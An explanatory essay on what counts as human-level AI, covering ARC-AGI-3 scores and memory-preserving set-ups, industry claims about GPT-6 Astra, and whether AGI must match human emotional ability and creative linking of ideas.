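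The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005. To pass, machines would have to do the jobs that people do for pay, and the share they could do acceptably would measure progress. Nilsson had in mind a general system that people could teach one job after another, rather than thousands of special-purpose programs, so his test covers learning as well as performance. Of the four tests, it is the closest to the survey definitions of human-level AI.

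Nobody has run Nilsson's test across the whole economy. The nearest thing is the test in Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). It gave AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and small games, that clients had paid professionals to complete. Evaluators judged the best agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of projects.

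By November 2026 the figure was 41.3%, the score Anthropic reported for its model Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same comparison gives about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, a competitor's model.

A sixteenfold increase in about a year is remarkable, but completing 41.3% of freelance projects doesn't mean an agent could do 41.3% of jobs. A freelance project comes with a written brief and ends on delivery. Many jobs also involve dealing with colleagues, noticing problems nobody has described and building up knowledge of one employer over years. The index also leaves out physical work. But a client can easily discard a bad attempt, so an agent that succeeds less than half the time could still take over a good deal of paid work.

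OpenAI has its own test for professional tasks, GDPval. According to EconoTimes (2026), the company reported no GDPval result for Astra, which left open whether Astra met the economic definition in OpenAI's charter.

### ARC-AGI-3 and learning from scratch

A system can do well in examinations and paid work by relying on what it learned in training. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that intelligence is better measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The puzzles he published with the paper grew into a series of tests called ARC-AGI.

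The first two generations of ARC-AGI used static puzzles, in which the test taker infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The best models now solve more than 95% of both, but some of that success may not come from the reasoning the puzzles are meant to test. Google's Gemini 3 once correctly used the puzzles' number code for colours, although its instructions had not mentioned the code. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation treats this as strong evidence that the puzzles were well represented in Gemini's training data.

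ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 unfamiliar games, most of them private. A game goes like this:

1. The system receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and a list of available actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The instructions tell it that it is playing a game and should win, but not how.
2. It chooses an action and sees what changes. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.
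3. From these changes it works out what the objects are and what each action does. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and their designers tried to avoid resembling existing video games.
4. It also has to discover the goal. In a game called FT09, small patterned tiles indicate which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it, as *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains.
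5. When it completes a level, it moves on to a harder one that builds on what it has learned. The first level is a tutorial, easy enough that random play sometimes solves it.

For each level, the evaluators divide a human baseline number of actions by the number the system took, then square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores 25% for the level. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. A cap keeps one lucky level from dominating the total, and later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on those levels, it scores 10%. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves.

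The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning at least two testers finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten testers finished the easiest of the 25 public games, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. Across all 25, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%. A pseudonymous critic, momom2, calls the contrast between "100%" for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to produce the result. That seems too harsh, since the early models could hardly play, but a score of 100% represents a competent player rather than a typical one.

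*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) and the ARC Prize results page give the latest scores, which depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the game.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported for the private games |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
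| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Astra's two scores differ because of memory. Before each move, a model like Astra reasons privately at length. The standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, discards that reasoning after the move and keeps only the notes the model chose to write down. The other set-up uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the reasoning from one request to the next. It also compresses the history when it grows too long, a step called compaction.

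About five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown how much this matters. Before the change, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work the game out afresh at every move, and the software deleted the oldest part of the record whenever it got too long. With retained reasoning and compaction enabled, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The model had solved open problems in mathematics, so its low official score looks like the second kind of error, where the procedure hides an ability.

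The gap between the two set-ups remains when Astra uses the same reasoning effort in both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six effort settings. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% with its reasoning preserved. The best run also cost less with reasoning preserved, at about $19,000 against $26,000. In a run at maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

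Which score is right depends on what one wants to compare. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard set-up, which also allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. But the human testers could remember why they had made their last move, so the 99.9% is fairer for comparing Astra with people. Chollet has accepted much of this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general-purpose settings legitimate if every customer can use them, but rules out software built for the test.

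That rule keeps a system from getting credit for human intelligence. With software that researchers at Duke University had written, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, so much of the intelligence in the first result was the researchers'.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, Information Age reports. He stressed that Astra could operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often faster than any person. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived and mentioned that the model had been trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026).

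Huang and Brockman both had a commercial interest in their claims. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while adding that it was "sort of" here. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Brockman himself described AGI as more of a mission or a spiritual concept, which makes his statement about an era nearly impossible to check.

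The AGI Society tried to check the claims anyway, by matching Astra's results to the tests that researchers had proposed. Astra did extremely well in places, scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Several of the proposed tests had no direct result. For Turing's game, the society could only cite evidence from earlier GPT models.

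The society also declined to credit Astra with the work of other systems. A stronger internal model had found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and Astra had only put the proof into a form that a computer could check. This raises the old question of whether AGI has to be a single system. The case that AGI has arrived is much stronger if it means that some collection of AI systems can do something than if it means that Astra can.

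Marcus pointed to a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had drawn up for a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Some of the tasks are fairly ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game or writing a legal brief without inventing cases. Others are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

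ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence on the video game task, and Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the task of turning written proofs into computer-checkable ones. Forrester, a research firm that thinks a barely competent AGI has arrived, objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. The scoring supports this objection, because a system that did everything except win prizes would score seven and fall short. To pass, it would have to do at least one thing that hardly any human can do. The list would probably identify a very capable AGI but could miss a less capable one.

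ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI either, although it called the result a major milestone. It had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and the next version, due in early 2027, will test invention. The warning is consistent with ARC Prize's earlier use of its data on human players as proof that AGI did not yet exist. If every AGI must be able to learn simple games as efficiently as people do, a system that fails the test is not an AGI, but passing removes only one reason for doubt. Toby Walsh, who ran one of the surveys of expert opinion, told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test, because of the "G" in AGI.

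A battery of tests is the obvious alternative to a single test. The framework that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 would assess AI on ten faculties, including perception, memory, attention and social cognition, and compare the results with people's, according to Fortune (2026). This would at least make it harder to claim that a system had reached AGI on the basis of one score.

### Would a fair test exclude Einstein?

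In February 2026, the journal *Nature* published a more careful case for AGI, a comment in which specialists in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science argued that current systems already have general intelligence. According to a summary by the Czech news site EuroZprávy.cz, their evidence includes the 73% result in Turing's game, gold-medal performance in mathematical olympiads and conversation in dozens of languages. They also say that general intelligence does not require perfection, the ability to do every conceivable task, resemblance to a human being, or superiority to all of humanity. They argue that even Albert Einstein and Marie Curie would fail if it required expert knowledge in every field.

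That is right about the strictest definitions, such as the press formula read literally. Anyone who believes that people have general intelligence cannot require universal expertise for it.

Rejecting a standard as too high doesn't settle which lower one to use, or show that today's systems meet it. Many of the doubts about Astra concern things that ordinary people can do. Einstein could not have removed an appendix, but he could find his way around an unfamiliar kitchen and remember last month's conversation. Walsh said he would "eat my hat" if nobody found something trivial that defeats Astra but not an eight-year-old.

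Suppose a test covers ten abilities. If passing requires expert performance on all ten, nobody passes. If it requires ordinary performance on all ten and expertise in one or two, Einstein and Curie pass, as do most working professionals, but a model that is expert at eight and hopeless at the other two still fails. The argument from Einstein is therefore an objection only to the first requirement.

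The second rule also has awkward cases. People with profound amnesia cannot retain new facts, yet few would say they lack general intelligence. The *Nature* comment makes a similar point about the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not reduce his intellect. So one missing faculty probably does not settle whether a machine is intelligent, even if it prevents the machine from doing most jobs.

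The argument does not apply to definitions based on work. Grace's survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which no individual person has ever been able to do. This is not a flaw in the definition, because Grace and her colleagues were asking when machines could replace human labour.

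## What would it take to match human emotional ability?

The main forecasting surveys never mentioned emotion, which matters to their definitions only because some paid work depends on it. Nurses, primary school teachers and hostage negotiators must handle other people's feelings, so a machine that does every task better than human workers, as Grace's definition requires, must handle them too. A machine that was very bad at nursing could still meet Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition. If patients prefer a human nurse simply because she is human, that doesn't count against a machine under Grace's instructions.

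Other people included emotional ability in their definitions of AGI, but "emotional ability" can mean at least five things. Suppose a patient who has just had a worrying scan result tells his nurse that he is fine.

- Recognising emotion: the nurse notices from his voice, his face or what he leaves out that he is frightened.
- Understanding its causes: she works out that he is thinking of his father, who died of the same disease.
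- Responding well: she sits down and asks about it, instead of reassuring him too quickly.
- Having states that do the work emotions do: her own worry puts him ahead of the paperwork and brings her back to his bed an hour later.
- Feeling: the worry is unpleasant for her.

A program could recognise fear, explain it and respond well without any state of its own that resembles worry. It could also have a state that works like worry, which in a hospital might interrupt its other tasks and move one patient up the waiting list, and still feel nothing. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, argued in 1967 that any system with several goals and limited attention needs a way to interrupt itself, and that emotion provides this in people.

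### Emotional intelligence and its tests

The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed a theory of emotional intelligence in 1990. They later divided it into four branches: perceiving emotions, using them to help thinking, understanding them, and managing them in oneself and in others. Someone using emotions to help thinking might save proofreading for when they feel gloomy, because they tend to notice more mistakes then. This branch requires having moods, while the other three can be described purely as skills.

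Because the theory treats emotional intelligence as an ability, its tests have right and wrong answers. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gives an example from the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding, in which a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace. The test-taker must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

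The answer is relief. The test's answers come from appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person judges an event, including whether it helps or harms their goals and who caused it. The theory predicts relief when something unwelcome ends. Regret would fit better if Alfonso had driven the supervisor out and now wished he hadn't.

### How a 2018 system classified a face or a voice

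Engineers had concentrated on recognizing emotions. Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave the field its name with her 1997 book *Affective Computing*, which argued that computers should be able to identify people's emotions and respond to them. Rana el Kaliouby, who founded Affectiva with Picard, explained the field's appeal to the futurist Martin Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* (Packt, 2018), his book of interviews with AI researchers. As a student, she spent hours a day with a laptop that could not detect how she felt. Microsoft's animated paper clip would pop up and offer help when she was 15 minutes from a deadline.

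By 2018 most of the leading systems used deep learning. Li and Deng (2018), in *Deep Facial Expression Recognition*, describe the usual method, which works roughly like this for a photograph:

1. Software finds the face and cuts away the background.
2. It locates landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and uses them to turn and rescale the face to a standard position.
3. A neural network converts the pixels into features. During training it has learned which patterns, such as raised lip corners, help to tell the labels apart.
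4. The network gives each label a score, perhaps 0.80 for happiness and 0.15 for neutral, and the program reports the highest.

The labels were usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, plus neutral. The psychologist Paul Ekman had proposed the first six as basic emotions that people in every culture recognise in the same way. The list leaves out many other emotions, including jealousy, envy and regret. These three seem to have no distinctive facial expression, according to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, so a classifier that analyses only faces is unlikely to detect them.

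Affectiva's software analyzed voices by measuring pitch, speed and energy and counting laughs and "um"s, while ignoring the words. El Kaliouby told Ford that words carry only 7% of the signal people use to judge one another's state of mind, against 55% for face and gesture and 38% for tone. These percentages come from experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian ran in the 1960s on how people judge a speaker's liking or dislike when the cues conflict. They don't hold for communication in general, where words can convey a lot, as when a patient mentions his father's death.

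The accuracy of emotion classifiers depended heavily on the pictures. *AffectNet* (2017) lists leading results of 93% on a set of laboratory recordings, 71% on photographs from the web and 56% on film clips. AffectNet is also a collection of web photographs, which researchers gathered with 1,250 search phrases in six languages. They hired 12 people to label 450,000 of the images. Two annotators who independently labelled the same 36,000 images agreed on only 60.7%. Searches for fearful faces returned about seven times as many happy faces as frightened ones. A classifier trained on such labels learns to predict which emotion an annotator would see in a face, which may differ from what the person felt.

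### Why a face is an unreliable guide

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) challenged the assumption behind these systems that faces reveal emotions. A scowl would reveal anger only if people usually scowled when they were angry and rarely scowled otherwise, across situations and cultures. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the expected face in about 19% of emotional episodes, ranging from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. Most studies didn't report how often the same face appeared when the emotion was absent.

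That missing number affects how reliably a scowl indicates anger. Suppose an office worker is angry for 5% of the day and scowls in 20% of those moments, but also scowls in 5% of all other moments, while concentrating or reading small print. Out of 1,000 moments, 50 are angry, and 10 of those include a scowl. The other 950 include about 48 scowls. Software that detected scowls perfectly and labelled each one as anger would be wrong about five times out of six and would miss 40 of the 50 angry moments.

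Microsoft was then advertising a service that would detect what people felt from their facial expressions. Barrett and colleagues concluded that such software detects facial movements, not emotions. El Kaliouby had a partial answer, because Affectiva compared people with others from their own region or country. It had a separate norm for China, for instance, and had found polite smiles more common in Asia. But she held that a smile means the same thing everywhere, although cultures have rules about showing it. Barrett and colleagues think the variation goes well beyond such rules. In one study, only eight of 55 winning judo fighters gave the kind of smile that psychologists associate with real happiness, and all eight were interacting with somebody at the time.

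People may still be good at recognising emotion, since they seldom have only a face to go on. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios, and their expressions were moderately consistent only for fear, happiness and surprise. Observers also judged the photographs differently when they knew the scenario. Matching people at recognising emotion therefore probably requires a good deal of understanding, which the classifiers of 2018 did not have.

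### Bodies, companions and nurses

Goertzel thought that a human-like AGI would need a sense of how cognition, emotion and movement mix in people, and that having a body would be the best way for a machine to get it. This was one of four steps he saw on the way to AGI. The argument is somewhat intuitive, since fear involves a racing heart and an urge to run, and a system that has only read about fear may be missing something. But the argument is about human-like AGI. Goertzel regarded the human level as an arbitrary point, so he probably didn't mean that every general intelligence needs human emotion.

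Cynthia Breazeal of MIT had tried something similar with Kismet, often called the first social robot, which she began in the late 1990s. She told Ford that an adult's emotional skill was out of reach, so she modelled the robot on an infant. Adults treat a baby as a full social being before it is one, and the baby develops emotional intelligence through those exchanges. Breazeal designed Kismet's face, voice and movements to draw out the same behaviour from people, so that the robot could eventually learn from it. The robot's software also contained simple drives for company, stimulation and rest, which, like emotions, helped determine what it did next.

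Twenty years later Breazeal still thought that nobody knew how to build a machine with deep emotional intelligence. She considered it arguably harder than vision or handling objects, because the machine has to infer what people believe, intend and want from what they do and say over time. She said that talking to a voice assistant in 2018 was like playing chess, because the two sides took turns, whereas in human conversation the listener's nods and frowns influence the speaker in mid-sentence. She wanted a robot that would complement people rather than copy them, and she doubted that it had to be exactly human for that.

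El Kaliouby's expectations were more practical. Affectiva was working with companies that made nurse avatars for phones and companion robots for terminally ill patients. She imagined one human nurse looking after 20 patients and stepping in when a robot couldn't handle a situation. She thought machines could already exhibit emotion, since a voice assistant that detected a user's annoyance could apologise and try again, but she said that actually having emotions was quite different.

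Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, objected to using machines as companions for elderly people in a February 2017 essay for Project Syndicate. She accepted that an AI system might recognise a limited range of emotions from someone's words, intonation, pauses or face. But companionship includes emotional conversations about personal memories, and she thought a machine would never match an appropriate human response to them. If it told somebody that it was sorry, the phrase would be "literally meaningless". Such words might comfort a person with dementia, but they would diminish that person's dignity. Boden wanted robots to fetch food from the fridge, and hoped that human carers would get more respect and better pay.

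Boden's essay makes a prediction about what machines will be able to say and a claim about whether their words will mean anything. The prediction can be tested, but the claim about meaning is harder to assess. A call-centre worker who reads condolences from a script may feel nothing either, and few people would call those words meaningless. Boden could reply that the worker at least knows what sorrow is. Her point about dignity seems stronger, because it doesn't rest on a theory of meaning. Someone who feels better because they falsely believe that a voice cares about them is still mistaken about something important. This objection is weaker when the user knows that the voice is a machine and finds the conversation helpful anyway.

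### Language models on the tests

Affectiva built its classifiers for one purpose. *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* (2024) contrasts such systems with large language models, in which emotional ability may emerge without anyone designing it. In December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five published tests of that ability. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations. They compared the scores with those of the groups on which the tests' designers had first tried them. These groups had 112 to 200 members each, many of them students. The models averaged 81% and the people 56%.

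| Test | What the test taker does | Models | People | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Chooses the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 78% | 52% | 25% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Mostly names the emotion someone is likely to feel | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test, Blends | Identifies two mixed or successive emotions | 85% | 67% | 20% |
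| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Picks the two thoughts they would have when upset at work | 86% | 56% | 50% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | Picks what they would do about a colleague's or client's emotion | 75% | 45% | 20% |

The scores expected from guessing follow from the number of answer options. Even the weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76%. All six models are now well behind the leading systems.

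The large lead probably overstates the difference in ability, especially on the regulation test. In one item, test takers choose what they would think if they had just finished an important project and their boss complained that other work had suffered. People who admit that they would think the boss unfair and consider quitting lose marks, and the human average was only six points above guessing. A model has no reactions at work to report truthfully, so it can simply pick the healthy thoughts.

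"Correct" also means agreement with experts or with a theory. The management test's answers come from a theory of when to collaborate, compromise, compete, accommodate or avoid. Each of these five responses is the correct answer to four of the 20 items. A model trained on the psychology literature may have an advantage over a tactful student who doesn't know the theory.

Some of the questions might also have been in the models' training data, since complete lists of items for three of the tests are available online. That is unlikely to explain all of their success, because the models also did very well on the regulation items, whose publication is restricted by copyright, though those items may have been in the training data too.

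Better evidence comes from the second half of the study, in which ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, including the answers. The 467 people who took an original test and its new version averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones. Other raters found that 88% of the new scenarios were not closely similar to any original. But the quality was uneven. People scored 93% on one new version, so it was too easy to show differences between them. They scored 47% on another, compared with 68% on the original, and on several items few people chose the supposedly correct answer. Those items may have been hard, or ChatGPT-4's answers may have been doubtful.

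*An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* (2024) found that how well GPT-3.5, an older model, did on the emotion-understanding test also depended on how it was prompted. One method had the model appraise the situation before naming an emotion.

This evidence all comes from short written scenarios from a Western setting. Schlegel and colleagues warn that real conversations are more ambiguous and require people to remember earlier remarks. They also mention a comparison in which raters found ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions on an online forum better and more empathetic than physicians'. That comparison is closer to real use and counts against Boden's prediction that machines would never match a good human response. But writing a single answer is still much easier than talking with a patient at the bedside for an hour. Live speech is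 also difficult because listeners can still usually tell a machine's voice from a person's, and a voice that sounds wrong could undermine well-chosen words.

### What a high score shows

The scores are strongest as evidence that a system understands emotion. A system that can say why Alfonso feels relief, and can invent a comparable case, has usable knowledge of how emotions arise. It acquired that knowledge without a human body or a childhood, which counts against any version of the embodiment argument that says understanding emotion requires a body. Goertzel's weaker claim, that a body is the best way to get a sense of the human mixture, could still be true.

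These results are weak evidence about recognising emotion. Schlegel and colleagues left out the Geneva test's section on recognising emotion from nonverbal cues, and the written scenarios they used already describe the cues. One describes a woman at a concert whose heart beats faster and who wishes the moment would last forever. The nurse in the earlier example has no such description, only a patient who says he is fine.

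A high score on responding well shows that a system can pick a good action from a list. People often know the right thing to do but are too tired or angry to do it, and Schlegel and colleagues expect AI systems to be more consistent. They are plausibly right about irritability. But a conversation has no list of options, and the system first has to notice that a response is needed. It may also have to remember the patient's father a week later, which would have been a problem for GPT-5 because its long-term memory was poor.

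The tests don't measure whether a system has states that set its priorities. A researcher could study this by putting an AI agent in charge of 20 simulated patients, mentioning a worrying symptom in one of them, and then giving the agent a lot of paperwork. If the agent kept returning to that patient without a reminder and took fewer risks with that patient's treatment, something in it would be serving part of the function of worry. An ordinary priority list might produce the same behaviour, so the researcher would also have to check whether the effect spread to decisions that nobody had programmed.

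Scores on these tests don't show whether a machine feels anything. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing about grief and joy, so they would describe both fluently whether or not they felt anything. The survey definitions don't require feeling. A machine that felt nothing would meet Grace's standard for nursing if it did the work better and more cheaply than a nurse.

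## Would such a system have to link disparate ideas creatively?

Popular accounts of AGI also described it as creative. In *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*, Robitzski (2018) wrote that experts used "AGI" to mean AI like the robots in films, which can "think creatively" and keep learning. Robitzski did not explain what creative thinking would involve. A more specific version of the claim is that AGI, unlike narrow AI, would connect ideas from unrelated fields.

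The contrast with narrow AI was doubtful even then. The World Economic Forum's *Robots might soon be able to demonstrate creativity* is a 2019 interview with the physicist and philosopher Arthur Miller, whose book described existing machines that combined insights from seemingly unrelated research. Moruzzi (2020), in *Artificial Creativity and General Intelligence*, came closer to stating a requirement, writing that an AGI should connect apparently different areas.

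It is fairly plausible that an AGI would need to be able to link disparate ideas creatively, but much less plausible that this ability alone would make a system an AGI.

### How people join ideas

In *The Act of Creation* (1964), the novelist and essayist Arthur Koestler called the ability to link disparate ideas "bisociation", which means seeing one thing in two frames of reference that people normally keep apart. One of his examples was Johannes Gutenberg, who knew how to stamp a design with a seal and, after watching a wine press at work, saw that a press could also push inked type evenly against paper. Koestler thought jokes work in much the same way, since a pun depends on a word that belongs to two lines of thought at once. His account describes the moment of success well, but it doesn't explain how anyone finds the right second frame among all the things they know that wouldn't help.

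In 1962 the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick proposed a mechanism for linking disparate ideas. One idea brings others to mind, some much more strongly than others. Most people who hear "table" think of "chair". In some people that link is so strong that little else comes up, while others can also reach weaker associations, such as "multiplication". Mednick expected the second group to be more creative, and he built the Remote Associates Test to measure this. Test takers see three words, such as *cottage*, *swiss* and *cake*, and must find a fourth that goes with all of them, in this case *cheese*. Few people think of cheese first when they hear "cake", so someone who follows only the strongest links gets stuck. But every item has one correct answer that its designer already knew, so the test measures how well people find existing connections, not whether they can make new ones.

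Margaret Boden, whose objections to robot companions came up earlier, distinguished three kinds of creativity in her 1990 book *The Creative Mind*:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when a poet describes a failing marriage as a shop going bankrupt.
- Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing set of rules, as when a composer writes a new fugue.
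- Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and arrived at new geometries.

She also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A child who notices without help that 1 + 3 + 5 is a square number has had a creative idea, although Greek mathematicians had it long before.

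Analogy is a more disciplined kind of combination. The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in 1983 that a good analogy carries over the relations between things and ignores their individual properties. In Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electrons to the planets. The analogy ignores the sun's heat and color but keeps a connected set of relations. The central body is much heavier than the others and attracts them, so they revolve around it. Somebody who knows that the nucleus is heavier than the electrons and attracts them can infer that they orbit it. The inference still needs checking. Electrons that moved like planets would radiate away their energy and fall into the nucleus almost at once, so physicists had to replace the model.

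### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published a medical hypothesis that he had assembled entirely from other people's articles. People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks, usually in the cold, in which the small arteries of their fingers and toes narrow and the skin turns white and numb. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help them. His argument went like this:

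1. Studies of fish oil had found that it makes blood less viscous, makes platelets (the cell fragments that form clots) less likely to stick together, and makes blood vessels less prone to constrict.
2. Studies of Raynaud's had found that patients tended to have viscous blood, sticky platelets and vessels that constricted too readily, and suggested that reversing these changes might ease the attacks.
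3. Fish oil should therefore push each of them in the direction that would help a patient.

Swanson drew on 25 published articles about fish oil and 34 about Raynaud's, but citations did not connect the two groups, so a specialist who followed the references in either literature would never have reached the other.

A small trial then supported the hypothesis but didn't settle it. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that researchers at Albany Medical College randomly assigned 32 patients to either 12 fish-oil capsules a day or an olive-oil placebo. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was taking which. Swanson quoted the team's preliminary conclusion that the supplements "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm". In the full results, the benefit appeared only in patients whose Raynaud's did not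 come from another disease.

Part of what Swanson did doesn't require general intelligence. He and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program called Arrowsmith, which takes two sets of article titles and lists the words and phrases they share. Such a program can find "blood viscosity" as a link between fish oil and Raynaud's without any information about what the words mean.

But it also turns up many useless connections. Suppose medicine has 10,000 topics. They form about 50 million pairs, and if one pair in a million would lead to a useful discovery, there are 50 to find. A program that discards 99% of the pairs but keeps all 50 good ones still leaves 500,000 candidates, of which only one in 10,000 is useful. Somebody then has to work out that fish oil lowers viscosity rather than raising it, that nobody has tried the treatment, and that it is safe enough to give to patients.

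Those judgements require a lot of medical knowledge, but they don't require human breadth. A program that knew medicine thoroughly and could do nothing else might make all of them, and it would still be narrow AI. Swanson's discovery is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that linking distant ideas is a sign of AGI.

### What an AGI would need

Some definitions used in 2018 implicitly required creativity. Grace's survey concerned machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which would include designing drugs and writing comedy. Müller and Bostrom's machine had to manage only most professions, so it could meet the definition without doing either.

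Another argument is that a general system has to cope with situations nobody prepared it for, and often the only way is to borrow an idea from somewhere else. A man locked out of his house might think of sliding a bank card past the latch, although bank cards aren't made for opening doors. An AI system that could never do this would be a poor candidate for AGI. But this argument only requires ideas that are new to the system. Most people never have an idea that is new in history, so a definition that required one would exclude them.

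It is difficult to establish even that an idea is new to a language model. A researcher can ask a person who solves the cheese puzzle whether they have seen it before. But nobody can read everything in a large model's training data, and a link that looks inventive may have appeared there many times.

Moruzzi accepts that general intelligence requires creativity, but suggests that a machine could have general intelligence and still not count as creative. Moruzzi's evidence is a 2019 survey of 203 people, most of them from academic backgrounds, who judged two paintings without knowing that an AI system had made one of them. About 41% called the human painting creative, and 29% called the AI painting creative. Asked directly, 90% said they would rather buy a painting by a person. Moruzzi argues that people see creativity as essentially human and feel cheated when a machine appears to have it.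 That may well be true, but people's attitudes are poor evidence of what a machine can do.

### The Lovelace test and move 37

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned her remark into a test in 2001. A machine passes if it produces something, such as a story, and its designers can't explain how, even with full knowledge of its structure, stored information and basic functions. The machine must also be able to repeat the process, which rules out hardware faults. Conventional programs fail because a designer with enough time can trace any output back to the code.

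Deep learning made the condition about explanation hard to apply. Engineers know exactly what arithmetic a neural network does, but they usually can't say what its millions of learned numbers stand for. If knowing the arithmetic counts as explaining the output, no program will ever pass. But if engineers must also know what the numbers stand for, an image classifier may pass by mistaking a bus for an ostrich, which nobody would call creative.

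Mark Riedl's 2014 revision, Lovelace 2.0, avoids the problem by dropping the explanation requirement. Instead, a human judge sets constraints and decides whether the result meets them. The judge might ask for a story in which aliens abduct a boy, and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. Meeting such constraints was hard for programs in 2018 and is easy for current language models, but the judge can always set harder ones.

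The best evidence for machine creativity in 2018 was AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in March 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when experts preferred the third or fourth. It estimated the chance of a human playing there at one in 10,000, but chose the move because its search of later positions showed better prospects of winning. Miller told the World Economic Forum's interviewer that the program had jumped beyond its programming and that this was "more than a glimpse of creativity". The interviewer had already objected that engineers build such a program precisely to find the best move. That is true of AlphaGo, but Lee was also trying to find the best move, so having that aim doesn't rule out creativity.

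Move 37 was impressive because it was good as well as improbable, and because human players learned from it. Improbability alone proves little, since most moves that a professional would play once in 10,000 times are blunders. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated about as unlikely as move 37.

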